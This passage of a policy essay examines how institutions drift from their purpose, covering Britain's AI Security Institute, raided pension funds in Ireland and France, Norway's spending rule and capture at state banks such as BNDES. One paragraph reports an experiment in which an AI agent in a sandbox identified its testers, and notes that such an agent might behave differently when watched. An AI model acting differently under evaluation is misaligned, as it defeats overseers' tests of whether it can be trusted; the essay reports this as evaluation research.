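However, narrowing an institute's remit loses it supporters as well as opponents. Groups that campaign against discrimination have much less reason to defend the new institute than the old one. AI Now, an American research institute that studies the social effects of AI, criticised the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where it thinks the systems are themselves a security risk.

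The most important criticism for catastrophic risk came from the Center for AI Policy, which argued that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that go wrong by themselves. An institute that worried only about misuse would overlook failures in the AI systems themselves. Meyer similarly thought that the renamed institute no longer seemed focused on AI running amok. If the critics were right, work on loss of control should have faded after February 2025.

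### The letter of November 2026

The UK institute's work on loss of control continued after its change of name. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, *Our fourth progress report* described its tests in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, the area closest to loss of control.

In December 2025, ten months after the change, the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. In April 2026 it described an experiment that had little to do with criminal use of AI. Its staff ran an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's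 research. An agent that can recognise its testers might behave differently in front of them, which would make it harder to establish whether it can be trusted unsupervised.

On 29 November 2026 Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter. Most of the published extracts concern the possibility of people losing control of AI. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day, within a few hours of his appearance before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers.

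The letter's main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were "now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter at length). Though "highly uncertain", they believed AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. Current safety techniques had significant limitations, and there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The prospect of self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

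Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had also found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. At the eight-month rate, the tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with about 5.3 times at a five-month rate.

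In perhaps the most important passage, the directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only once it was already under way. Elected politicians find it hard to act on such a warning because they would have to spend money and annoy companies before anyone could prove the danger. An institute whose mandate covered only demonstrable risks would have had trouble issuing this warning.

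The UK institute dropped the subjects that ministers told it to drop, so Birtwistle's objection about bias still holds. It kept working on the most severe risks, including the danger from AI systems themselves, contrary to the critics' prediction about loss of control.

The letter is weaker evidence of the institute's independence. Burnham had become prime minister in July 2026 and wanted AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. A frightening letter from his own experts helped him, and he quoted it to MPs the same day. A letter that embarrassed a prime minister would be stronger evidence, for instance one reporting that a company whose investment he was courting had released a dangerous model. The letter may also owe something to Burnham's interests, and the institute might have written more cautiously under his predecessor.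 The December 2025 report and the April experiment avoid this problem because they came before he took office.

The government's next steps mildly redirected the institute. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also gave the institute the new work of publishing proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and helping other countries with its expertise. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not specify how much would go to each.

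Nobody is likely to object to the institute receiving extra money and a seat at a summit. But writing standards and advising foreign governments take up the time of the senior scientists who run its tests. If its testing falls behind in 2027, this popular extra work will more likely be the cause than the institute's change of name.

### Two funds with openly changed purposes

Norway and Australia have both recently and publicly changed the purposes of large state funds. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies. Since 2004 it has had ethical guidelines, under which an independent Council on Ethics recommends that the central bank exclude companies involved in, for example, grave abuses in war or severe environmental damage. In August 2025 the central bank excluded five Israeli banks and Caterpillar, the American maker of bulldozers, because of their links to Israeli conduct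 in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled".

In November 2025 Norway's parliament voted, at the government's request, to pause the council's recommendations for exclusion while a commission worked on new guidelines, due by October 2026. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, argued that the existing rules might soon force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest American technology companies, and that it would then no longer be a broad fund that follows world markets. Opponents thought the government was giving in to pressure from Washington. During such a pause, the fund can stay invested in a company whose conduct would have led to exclusion under the old rules.

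The Norwegian dispute resembles the British one over bias. In both countries the government set aside a secondary ethical duty and said it was protecting the main one. Norway's case is clearer, because the fund was already 14 years old when it acquired the guidelines. Neither its founding purpose nor the rule limiting what the government may spend from it changed. People who care about the ethics of the portfolio have still lost something. But parliament made the change in an open vote, whereas Americans learned from newspapers quoting unnamed people that their AI centre had stopped publishing.

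Australia added a purpose to its Future Fund, whereas Norway suspended one. The fund was set up in 2006 to cover the pensions the government owes to public servants. In November 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, told its board to consider the national priorities of more housing, the move to cleaner energy, and better infrastructure when investing. They kept the fund's target of earning 4 to 5 percentage points a year above inflation and said the government would not start withdrawing money until at least 2032–33. The opposition accused them of interfering with the nation's savings.

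The ministers defended the instruction by saying that the board need only pursue the priorities where they were consistent with strong returns. But if a housing project offers the best return available for its risk, the board should have bought it anyway, and if it does not, buying it costs the fund money. The instruction can therefore do good without harming the fund only by making the board look at projects it had overlooked, or by deciding between equally good investments. Either is possible, but neither would justify much political controversy.

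A small cost is hard to see even when a fund has a target. On a fund of about A$230 billion, losing a tenth of a percentage point means losing A$230 million a year. If the fund's returns typically vary by 7 percentage points from one year to the next, the average return over ten years would still be uncertain by about 2 points, some twenty times the loss. An outsider could not see the cost in the accounts and would have to look at individual investments and ask whether the board would have made them without the instruction.

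An AI evaluation body might one day get a similar instruction to consider national competitiveness wherever that is consistent with safety. Unlike an investment fund, it would have no target return to be judged against, and if its reports were confidential, outsiders would have no equivalent of a fund's list of investments to examine.

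## Spending a long-term fund on the needs of the day

Australia's ministers gave the Future Fund new priorities but did not spend its money. Governments in trouble often go further and spend the savings. Typically, a government sets money aside in a good year for a distant purpose and passes a rule against using it early. Then a crisis or a budget shortfall comes, and the fund is the largest pool of ready money the state owns. The legislature amends the rule, usually with an assurance that the change is limited, and the fund takes on a second purpose. The second purpose tends to displace the first because it helps current voters.

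A long-term fund can be spent on current needs even when everyone involved acts honestly and sensibly. As in the flood plain example, the problem is time inconsistency, because a promise to save the fund may make sense in a good year but no longer be worth keeping when a bad year comes.

### Ireland's fund for the pensions of 2025

Ireland set up the National Pensions Reserve Fund in 2001 to help pay for state pensions between 2025 and 2055, when the country would have many more old people. Its founders had evidently thought about how a future minister might take money from it. The *National Pensions Reserve Fund Act, 2000* required the finance minister to pay in 1 per cent of gross national product every year until 2055. A commission with no serving politicians or civil servants ran the fund and had to seek the best return at a risk it found acceptable. It could not buy Irish government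 debt, take control of a company, or pay anything into the state budget before 2025.

By early 2009 the two main banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, badly needed capital. The government promised each €3.5 billion. It planned to take €4 billion of the total from the fund's existing money and the rest from two years' contributions paid early. The commission replied that it could not "justify" such an investment under its remit, according to IPE's *NPRF could not 'justify' bank recapitalisation*, so the government changed the remit. The bill to change it dates from 27 February and became law on 5 March, according to the timeline of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament.

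The new law, the *Investment of the National Pensions Reserve Fund and Miscellaneous Provisions Act 2009*, let the minister order the fund to buy shares in a listed bank if he thought this necessary to remedy "a serious disturbance in the economy". He had to consult the central bank's governor and the financial regulator first, but neither could veto the order. The ban on payments before 2025 stayed in force. The government did not need to lift it, because buying a bank's shares is an investment and not a payment to the budget.

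Few deputies in the Dáil, the lower house, defended the pensioners of 2025. In the Oireachtas (2009) record of the debate, the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, called the plan a "prudent balance" between an urgent priority and the long term, and promised that the bank shares and any return on them would stay in the fund. A deputy from Fine Gael, the main opposition party, complained that the government wanted to "raid that fund in order to save the banks". But the three reasons Fine Gael's formal amendment gave for rejecting the bill concerned the markets' view of the plan, a rival plan for the banks, and bankers' pay. The party also wanted the state to consider pausing payments into the fund until the deficit came down.

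A deeper change came in late 2010, when parliament passed the *Credit Institutions (Stabilisation) Act 2010* as Ireland took emergency loans from the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The act made pensions the fund's third purpose, after investments ordered by the minister and payments to the state budget. Within two years the government had found a way around every main rule set in 2000.

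| Rule of 2000 | What the government changed |
|---|---|
| Minister pays in 1 per cent of gross national product every year | 2009: money for the banks counts towards it. 2010: minister may skip 2012 and 2013 |
| Best return at an acceptable risk | 2009: does not apply to bank shares bought on the minister's orders |
| No control of any company | 2009: same exception. By the end of 2013 the fund owned 99.8 per cent of AIB |
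| No Irish government debt | 2010: minister may order the fund to buy it |
| No payment to the budget before 2025 | 2010: minister may order payments in 2011, 2012 and 2013 |

The fund put a total of €20.7 billion into the two banks, according to *National Pensions Reserve Fund* by the National Treasury Management Agency, which managed the fund. That was more than the roughly €18.5 billion the state had paid into it through an opening transfer and nine years of regular contributions.

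The rest of the fund, €6.8 billion at the end of 2013, was still officially for pensioners. But from 2011 the commission expected ministers to redirect the money to the Irish economy, so it reduced its exposure to shares, sold private equity and property, and by the end of 2013 held 36 per cent of this portfolio in cash. A fund with a horizon of 2055 would have had little reason to do that. The commission's investments therefore began to drift from the fund's official purpose more than three years before the law changed.

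On 22 December 2014 the whole fund, then worth €22.2 billion, passed to a new Ireland Strategic Investment Fund, which invests commercially to support jobs and economic activity in Ireland. The permission to skip contributions had run out at the end of 2013, and resuming them would have cost about €1.6 billion in 2014, but abolishing the fund ended the duty to pay. The government, now led by Fine Gael, told parliament in July 2015 that the need to provide for pensions had "not abated", but that jobs were "the immediate priority" (Oireachtas, 2015).

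### France's pension reserve

France's Fonds de réserve pour les retraites (FRR), set up in 1999, was meant to hold €150 billion by 2020 and help cover pension deficits until 2040, while the large post-war generation was in retirement. It never came close to that sum. Its income depended partly on uncertain sources, such as privatisations and surpluses elsewhere in the pension system, and by 2010 it had received only about €32 billion.

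Then the 2008 crisis left a shortfall in the pension accounts. Parliament stopped the contributions and ordered the fund to pay €2.1 billion a year from 2011 to 2024 to the agency that repays the social security system's debts. In 2020, after the pandemic began, Parliament ordered a further €1.45 billion a year from 2025 to 2033. Most of the money meant for the pensions of the 2020s and 2030s has gone to cover pensions the state had already paid.

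Philippe Juvin (2026), who reports on the budget for the National Assembly's finance committee, estimates that the fund would now hold about €67 billion if governments had stopped paying in but otherwise left it alone. It held €20.7 billion at the end of 2025. *Constituer des réserves dans un système de retraite par répartition* (2025), a working paper for the government's pensions advisory council, the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, found that none of that money is available for future pensions.

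Spending the fund has a respectable economic defence. Saving makes little sense for a state that borrows at a higher rate than its savings earn, and the same council, the Conseil d'orientation des retraites (2019), pointed out that between 2004 and 2012 France borrowed at 3.66 per cent on average while the fund earned 3.5 per cent. Paying off debt also helps future taxpayers. But those years were terrible for shares. From 2010 to 2025 the fund earned 4.4 per cent a year, about 3 points more than French debt cost on average, so France would have gained by keeping the money invested, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2010.

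### What a raid costs, and when it is worth it

If a fund of 1,000 earns 3 per cent a year after inflation and the government spends 3 per cent of its value each year, the government gets 30 a year and the fund stays at 1,000 for ever. If it spends 6 per cent, the fund shrinks by 3 per cent a year and holds about 544 after 20 years (1,000 × 0.97²⁰). Spending starts at 60 but falls along with the fund, and from the 24th year it is below the 30 a year that the lower rate would still provide.

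A single emergency withdrawal does less damage if the government then returns to the old spending rule. If it takes 200 in a crisis and goes back to spending 3 per cent a year, the fund holds 800 after 20 years and pays out 24 a year instead of 30.

On that test, Ireland's decision of 2009 looks much better than its decision of 2014. A pension fund would have been little use to people retiring in 2025 if the banks and then the state had failed in 2010, and having cash available spared Ireland some borrowing when lenders were already nervous. Much of the money also came back. When the state sold the last of these AIB shares in June 2025, it was about €0.6 billion ahead on the €29.4 billion it had invested in three banks, according to the Department of Finance's *State's shareholding in AIB reduces to zero following further successful share disposal* (2025).

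That is breaking even only in cash terms, and it leaves out the banks that collapsed altogether. At 3 per cent a year for ten years (an assumed rate and period), the fund's €20.7 billion would have grown to about €27.8 billion. The difference of about €7 billion may still be a fair price for a working banking system, but the pension fund no longer existed by the time the last of the money came back.

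The case for the 2014 change was much weaker. Ireland had left the emergency loan programme by then, and a government can argue in any year that jobs are more urgent than pensions thirty years away.

### Norway's single exit

Norway puts all the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund, and money can leave only through a transfer to the state budget. Each year's transfer equals the non-oil deficit, the gap between what the state spends and what it raises from everything except petroleum. A Norwegian speaker explained this system to an Irish parliamentary committee in May 2023 (Oireachtas, 2023).

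The Norwegian Government's *Government Pension Fund Act* requires a resolution of the Storting, Norway's parliament, for any transfer. The limit on the amount is a guideline that appears in neither the Act nor the constitution. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they put at 4 per cent at first and 3 per cent from 2017. Spending the full estimate shrinks the fund if the estimate is too high. For example, a fund of 1,000 that earns 3 per cent and pays out 4 per cent falls to about 818 in 20 years. Every party in parliament except the Progress Party backed the reduction to 3 per cent, according to the encyclopedia article *The budgetary rule*. Ireland's parliament, by contrast, repeatedly loosened its rule.

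Although a simple majority could change nearly all of this, the rule has survived, probably in large part because of the deficit transfer. Ireland and France had funds that were supposed to grow even while the state was borrowing, so with every bad budget people asked why the state was still saving. Norway's transfer covers the budget deficit first, and the fund keeps only what is left. The argument that won in Paris, that a state should not borrow in order to save, therefore has much less force in Norway.

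The Act also requires the main fund to invest abroad. Under such a rule, Irish ministers could not have ordered their fund to buy shares in a domestic bank, as they did in 2009, without first changing that rule too.

The guideline also allows for bad years. IPE reported that the government spent 3.6 per cent of the fund in 2021, during the pandemic, and planned to spend 2.6 per cent in 2022. Ireland's Act of 2000 had no such flexibility, so ministers had to add a clause during an emergency, and the one they wrote was broad.

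Norwegians also benefit from their fund now. It was worth about 490 per cent of mainland GDP in 2024, according to the IMF, so 3 per cent of it comes to nearly 15 per cent of mainland GDP every year. Any party that expects to govern expects to spend that money, so it has a reason to stop its rivals from spending the capital. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its fund. Ireland's fund, by contrast, was not due to pay anything towards pensions before 2025.

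Luck also explains much of Norway's record. The country has been rich enough to avoid choosing between its banks and its pensions, so nobody knows whether it would keep to the guideline in a crisis like Ireland's.

Ireland has since tried again with the Future Ireland Fund, created by a 2024 law. This time the original law provides for emergency withdrawals. If the state's borrowing costs exceed the fund's return, the government may take up to 5 per cent of the fund's value, even if this reduces the capital, but only if the Dáil votes for it, according to legalblog.ie. This might work better than an absolute ban, because a minister who badly needs money can ask for a limited amount instead of the whole fund.

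### What a government could raid in an AI body

The American and British AI bodies are funded by yearly budgets and have no savings to lose. Some of their supporters might reasonably want an endowment, so that a hostile treasury could not cut off their money. At a spending rate of 3 per cent, replacing the American centre's $10 million a year would take about $330 million, and replacing the British institute's roughly $80 million would take about $2.7 billion. Sums that large would look idle to politicians in every budget crisis for decades. The body would be safer if its founding law defined an emergency, capped what a government could take, and required a public vote.

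A national wealth fund that collected taxes from AI companies, or shares in them, would need a spending rule for the same reason. It would also have a problem that Norway avoids by investing abroad. If the fund held mostly AI shares, an AI disaster would cut its value just when the government most wanted the money. If the value halved, so would the amount the government could spend under a 3 per cent rule.

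If developers paid a levy straight to the evaluator, less money would sit unspent. But a government can divert a levy before it arrives. Between 2011 and 2015, according to Juvin, France sent its debt agency €7.7 billion in taxes on income from capital that would previously have gone to the pension reserve. If a government diverted an AI levy, companies would keep paying it but the evaluator would get a smaller share.

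Computing power is easier to take than money because no legislature has to vote. Suppose an evaluator keeps some chips free to test a model released without warning within days of its release. Those chips sit idle most weeks, so a ministry with an urgent project will notice them and may take them. It may well give them back, but the evaluator would not have had them to test any dangerous model that came out in the meantime. The accounts would not show this loss, because they would list the same hardware at the end of the year as at the start.

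Staff time is the easiest resource to divert to immediate needs. If a body with 20 specialists sends eight of them to work on a crisis for three months, it uses 24 of its 240 person-months for the year, or a tenth, without breaking any rule. The money for Britain's AI testing is similarly exposed because the Budget's £500 million also has to protect hospitals, among other things. A bad year for hospitals could use up money that might have gone to testing.

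Some of these diversions would be justified. If an AI-driven attack were shutting down hospitals, nobody would want the country's best people to continue a two-year study of loss of control. But cyber emergencies may come every few months, and a body that responds to all of them may never get back to long-term research. A fixed date for returning the staff would help. Ireland also had fixed dates, but when the last one passed, the government found it cheaper to drop the duty than to resume it.

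## How borrowers and politicians captured state banks

Ireland and France passed laws to spend their pension savings, so anyone could see who was responsible. A state bank can drift from its purpose gradually, through individual loans, without any new law.

Capture happens when a public body serves a political patron, or those it regulates, funds or tests, instead of the public. The best-known explanation is in the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter about the article that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

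One of Stigler's examples was the American limit on oil imports, which he thought cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each American. Hardly anyone will study energy policy or change their vote to save $25, while a refiner with millions at stake will hire a lobbyist. Small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member stands to gain enough to justify the expense, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to the economics site ProMarket (2021). Politicians respond to these groups because parties need "votes and resources". A congressman who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the public barely notices the savings.

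Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many lorries, roads were good, and rail journeys were long, which made lorries less of a threat to the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. His other main test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws, gave much weaker results, which he admitted were "not robust". "As a rule" was a large claim to rest on this evidence, and a later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

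### Why a bank is an easy target

Stigler also argued that industries seldom lobby for cash because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. He expected established firms to prefer rules that keep rivals out and to seek cash only if something limits who can get it.

A development bank's loan committee gives large benefits to a few firms and spreads the cost across the public. Cheap credit is scarce, so someone has to choose who gets it, and the chosen firms can reward whoever chose them. *What Do Development Banks Do?* (Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues, 2012) reports that Brazil's subsidised rate was usually about 7.5 percentage points below the market rate. At that discount, a loan of 1 billion reais saves the borrower 75 million reais a year, which costs each of about 190 million Brazilians roughly 40 centavos. A company that would have built something useful with the same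 money also loses, and it will probably never find out which firm got the loan instead.

A borrower can repay a political favor without a bribe, by donating to a campaign, hiring an official who is about to retire, or opening a factory in a politically important state just before an election.

### The Reconstruction Finance Corporation

The US Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1932 to rescue banks and railways during the Depression. In the Second World War it financed the defence programme, and Jesse Jones, who had long run it, told senators that it could lend "any amount, any length of time, any rate of interest" to anybody, according to an essay published by the Cato Institute. After the war, Congress withdrew the corporation's wartime powers but let it keep lending to ordinary businesses, and soon had it finance prefabricated houses too (Financial History, 2022).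 With both emergencies over, it no longer had an obvious test of who deserved a loan.

In *Operations of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1948), the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency called attempts at political influence "a constant menace to sound administration". A subcommittee under Senator J. William Fulbright then spent 1950 reviewing individual loans. It found that the corporation's five directors had approved many of them against the advice of their most experienced examiners and for no compelling reason, according to the committee's *Study of Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1951).

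The 1949 loans to Central Iron & Steel were among the worst. Staff were about to reject the company's application automatically when one director, William Willett, had it given to a different examiner. Every other examiner and reviewer objected, but the company got $6.3 million. A month after the second loan, the new examiner left for a $15,000-a-year job with the lawyers who had pressed the company's case. They paid him $5,000 on the day he started and described it as four months' salary in advance.

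Some of the other testimony is less convincing. A lawyer for Texmass Petroleum swore that Merl Young, a former examiner with White House connections, had offered to help with its loan application for $85,000. Texmass made no deal with Young and still borrowed $10.1 million. TIME reported that Young denied everything. People who sell influence have reason to exaggerate it, and they can claim credit for loans that would have been approved anyway. The committee accused the directors of misusing their authority but made no accusation against the outsiders who had pressured them.

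Founders often use a board to shield an institution from influence, but the committee thought this board had made the corporation easier to influence, because each of the five directors could blame the others for a bad loan. The committee wanted one governor whom Congress could hold responsible. The corporation got a single head in 1951, but its reputation never recovered, and in 1953 Congress voted to wind it up.

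### Brazil's national champions

BNDES, Brazil's development bank, first financed energy and transport, then metals, oil, chemicals and cement. In the 1970s it began investing more directly in companies' shares. Lazzarini and colleagues calculated that by 2010 it was lending more than three times as much as the World Bank and supplying 21 per cent of all credit to Brazil's private sector.

The Treasury funded much of the growth after 2008 by borrowing at market rates and lending the money to BNDES, which lent it on at the subsidised rate. The Treasury had lent BNDES roughly R$400 billion by 2014, and taxpayers covered the difference between the two rates for years afterwards. But a loan to a state bank does not look like spending in the year the government makes it, so the subsidy received much less scrutiny than an ordinary grant would have.

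Under President Lula (2003–2010), the bank also helped build "national champions", companies big enough to compete abroad. The campaign group Global Forest Coalition (2016) quotes an estimate that the bank invested about R$18 billion in five of them, mostly in industries with little innovation. The best known is the meat company JBS. The bank later commissioned two law firms to investigate its dealings with JBS and two related companies, and their findings appear in BNDES's *Resumo do Relatório para o Banco Nacional de Desenvolvimento Econômico e Social*.

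| Date | What the bank provided | Purpose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Loan of R$187 million | Buying Swift Armour in Argentina | JBS repaid it in cash |
| 2007 | R$1.13 billion for JBS shares | Buying Swift Foods in the United States | The bank owned 12.6 per cent of JBS |
| April 2008 | R$996 million for JBS shares, partly through a shared fund | Buying National Beef and Smithfield's beef business | American competition authorities blocked the National Beef purchase |
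| 2008 | R$2.5 billion for 27 per cent of Bertin, another meat company | Bertin's expansion | The financial crisis hurt Bertin, and JBS merged with it in 2009 |
| December 2009 | R$3.47 billion for bonds convertible into shares | Buying Bertin and the American chicken producer Pilgrim's Pride | The bank converted the bonds in 2011 and owned 33.4 per cent of JBS |
| 2011 and 2016 | Loans of R$3.07 billion to Eldorado, a sister company | A pulp mill and its eucalyptus forests | |

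The bank had foreseen that US authorities might block JBS's purchase of National Beef, and its contract allowed it to sell its shares back to JBS if they did. When they blocked the purchase, the bank extended the deadline instead. It later let JBS count US$169 million of the money towards an Australian company JBS had already bought, and spend the other US$801 million on other takeovers.

The bank's JBS bonds were meant to convert into shares in the company's American subsidiary once it listed on the stock market, with a 10 per cent penalty if it never did. JBS dropped the listing, and the bank accepted shares in the Brazilian parent without the penalty. According to a document posted by the legal news site ConJur (2023), the bank said that the penalty would have been due only at the final deadline and that converting early was safer. If the penalty applied to the whole sum, it would have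 been about R$347 million.

The law firms found many more cases in which staff ignored or waived the bank's policies, changed important contract terms, or treated a company as having met its obligations when it had not met every condition. They concluded that the staff had business reasons. Two recurring reasons were that the government wanted Brazilian companies to expand abroad and that the bank had become JBS's largest minority shareholder, so harm to JBS would also hurt the bank.

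The shareholding is the more troubling explanation for the bank's leniency, because it would apply even if everybody were honest. A lender with no shares gains R$100 from a R$100 penalty. A lender that owns a third of the company gains only about R$67, because its shares lose about R$33 in value. On this arithmetic, the bank should still have insisted on its penalties. But leniency would look prudent if strictness might bring down a company in which the bank had invested billions, and each new investment made it harder to be strict about the previous one.

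Governments that buy shares in AI developers would have the same problem. A government that owned a third of a developer would lose money whenever its evaluators delayed one of the developer's models, and its finance ministry would know the size of the loss.

The most serious allegation came from Joesley Batista, the former chairman of JBS, who said in a plea bargain that he had bribed Guido Mantega to help the deals go through. Mantega ran BNDES from 2004 to 2006 and was then finance minister until 2015. Batista also said that he had paid nobody on the bank's technical staff, did not know how Mantega used his influence there, and often found the bank's terms unfavourable.

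The law firms reviewed more than 400,000 documents and found no direct evidence of corruption, or that Mantega or anyone else had improperly influenced the bank. But this was the bank's own inquiry, and it had large gaps. The server backups held no emails from before 2010, by which time the bank had made most of the JBS investments, and the investigators could not question Mantega or JBS's executives. They said they could not rule out improper influence.

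BNDES, a bank founded to pay for infrastructure, kept its stakes in corporate champions after the government that began the policy had left office. It started selling them in December 2019, beginning with the one in the meatpacker Marfrig, The Rio Times reported. Magalhaes and Mano reported for Reuters that BNDES was still one of the main owners of the meat company JBS, with 20.8 per cent, when it abstained on the company's plan for a dual share listing.

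### What donors and governors got

Individual loans can show how capture works, but estimating its effect on a bank's overall lending requires comparing many firms. Brazil suits this research because its candidates must declare who paid for their campaigns.

Claessens, Feijen and Laeven (2007), in *Political Connections and Preferential Access to Finance*, followed 84 listed Brazilian companies through the elections of 1998 and 2002 and measured how much their bank debt grew, as a share of assets, in the four years after each vote. Companies that gave more to candidates for the lower house borrowed more afterwards. An extra R$200,000 or so in donations went with an increase of about 9 percentage points, when bank debt averaged about a quarter of assets. The donors also earned lower returns than other firms, so the extra credit was probably misallocated. The estimated cost was at least 0.2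 per cent of GDP a year.

The method compares each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the result. A company might still donate more and borrow more because it is planning a big expansion, although the result held when the researchers controlled for past sales growth. The data cover debt from both state and private banks, so they can't show that state banks gave the favours.

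In Pakistan, firms with a director who had run for office borrowed twice as much as other firms and defaulted 50 per cent more often, according to a study of individual loans by Khwaja and Mian that Claessens and colleagues summarise. The extra loans came entirely from government-owned banks.

Lazzarini and colleagues studied BNDES using the accounts of 286 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. If the bank was doing its job, its loans should have led borrowers to invest more or become more profitable. Neither happened consistently, and the main change was that their interest bills fell. The borrowers tended to be good performers that could probably have raised the money elsewhere, so the bank was not propping up failing companies either. *Government Banks and Interventions in Credit Markets* describes a similar result for jobs after a later credit push through Brazil's government banks. Lending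 rose a lot, but employment growth at the firms did not change substantially.

Donations affected which companies got BNDES loans. Each additional winning candidate a company had backed was associated with about US$28 million more in loans, and each additional losing candidate with about US$24 million less. The lower interest on US$28 million was worth between US$1.1 million and US$3.4 million to the company, while the average declared donation to a winner was about US$23,000 in 2002 and US$44,000 in 2006. Companies may have given much more off the books, but even ten times the declared amount would have been less than the interest they saved.

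Lazzarini and colleagues doubted that officials were simply exchanging loans for donations. Donors to winning candidates also tend to win public contracts, and BNDES often financed large public projects, so companies may have received loans because they had won contracts. The sample covers about 31 per cent of the bank's loans, all to large companies, and the researchers could not measure wider benefits such as work for suppliers. Small firms may have needed the money more. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found that the bank's shareholdings did help companies between 1995 and 2002, before Brazil's stock market grew and gave large firms another source of capital. Part of the bank's drift may therefore have come from continuing to lend to the same kind of company after such companies had stopped needing its money.

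Politicians also had reason to influence the bank's lending, since Brazil's president appoints the head of BNDES and wants friendly state governors to be re-elected. *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* (Carvalho, 2013) tracked employment between 1995 and 2005 at about 1,500 large manufacturers, in every state where they operated. In the run-up to a governor's re-election campaign, companies in industries that the bank favoured increased their workforce by 7 to 10 per cent in states run by the president's allies, compared with other states. The increase came only where the governor had narrowly won the previous election and so faced serious competition. Smaller companies and those in other industries, which relied much less on the bank, showed no such increase. BNDES lending in the allied states rose by about 27 per cent.

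Most of these jobs had moved from one state to another. Companies with plants in several states later grew more slowly in states run by the president's opponents, so the total number of jobs in the country stayed about the same. Carvalho estimated that the jobs moved equalled between 18 and 36 per cent of all those the companies created in the period.

This is the most persuasive of the Brazilian studies, because any non-political explanation would have to account for the timing, the close races and the favoured industries together. A regional boom, for example, would not explain why hiring rose around elections and only at firms that could borrow from BNDES. But Carvalho had only state totals for lending, so he inferred that the companies that hired were the ones that borrowed. He could not entirely rule out that governments were doing the same companies some other favour, and he could not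 measure how much output Brazil lost.

Brazil is not unusual in this. *Politicians and Banks* (Dinç, 2005) compared government-owned and private banks across many countries. It found that in emerging markets, government-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks, by about 11 per cent of their loans. The comparison removes the effect of a boom that lifts both kinds of bank, but the gap could also open because private banks become cautious before a vote. Totals for whole banks also can't show who got the money.

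The patron can also be a foreign government. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) studied the World Bank, whose largest shareholder is the United States, using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Ten seats on the UN Security Council go to countries that serve two-year terms, and a country's need for roads or clinics does not rise when it takes a seat. Yet countries received more World Bank projects while they held one, though the loans were no larger. The most likely reason is that powerful shareholders wanted their votes. The pattern can't show who asked for what, and some of the additional projects may have been good ones.

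### How much proof to ask for

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Carpenter and Moss, sets a strict standard for claims of capture. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did something that plausibly caused it. Under this standard, an official who helps a company by mistake, or because voters wanted it, has not been captured. People often use the word more loosely, to mean only that a public body made a decision they dislike.

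JBS does not clearly meet this standard. There is a fairly good case that policy left the public interest, because BNDES exists to finance what private lenders neglect, and JBS had already sold shares on the São Paulo stock exchange before the bank first bought any. But an elected government had openly decided to build national champions, and its supporters would say that this was in the public interest. Batista's own account shows intent, but evidence that his payments changed any decision at the bank is missing. The government's redirection of the bank, followed by the bank's reluctance to reduce the value of its own stake in JBS, could explain nearly everything in the table.

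The governors in Carvalho's study come closer to meeting the standard for capture, if it is extended to cover political patrons as well as industries. Lending and jobs moved where and when the president's allies needed them. It is hard to think of a public purpose that would produce the same pattern, though intent still has to be inferred.

Such a strict standard makes sense for accusing a particular official, but it is too demanding for deciding whether to take precautions. Influence exerted in conversation leaves little trace, and the law firms in Brazil thought many of the important exchanges were probably spoken or sent on personal phones. The Senate's investigators in 1950 had better evidence because Walter Dunham, a director of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, had kept office records of his visitors and calls. Although he sat on the board as a Republican, the records showed that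 his most frequent visitors were people sent by the chairman of the Democratic National Committee and the chairman's assistants.

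## Evaluators that depend on those they judge

A developer may badly want a favourable verdict from an AI evaluation body. Stigler's theory explains capture by the votes and money that an industry can offer, but an evaluator can soften its verdicts without being offered anything, because it depends on the developer to do its work. It needs the model and usually some help from the engineers who built it, and many of the specialists it would like to hire work for developers. A private auditor also needs fees. A developer can withhold all of these, which gives the evaluator a reason to tone down a finding or delay it until it no longer matters.

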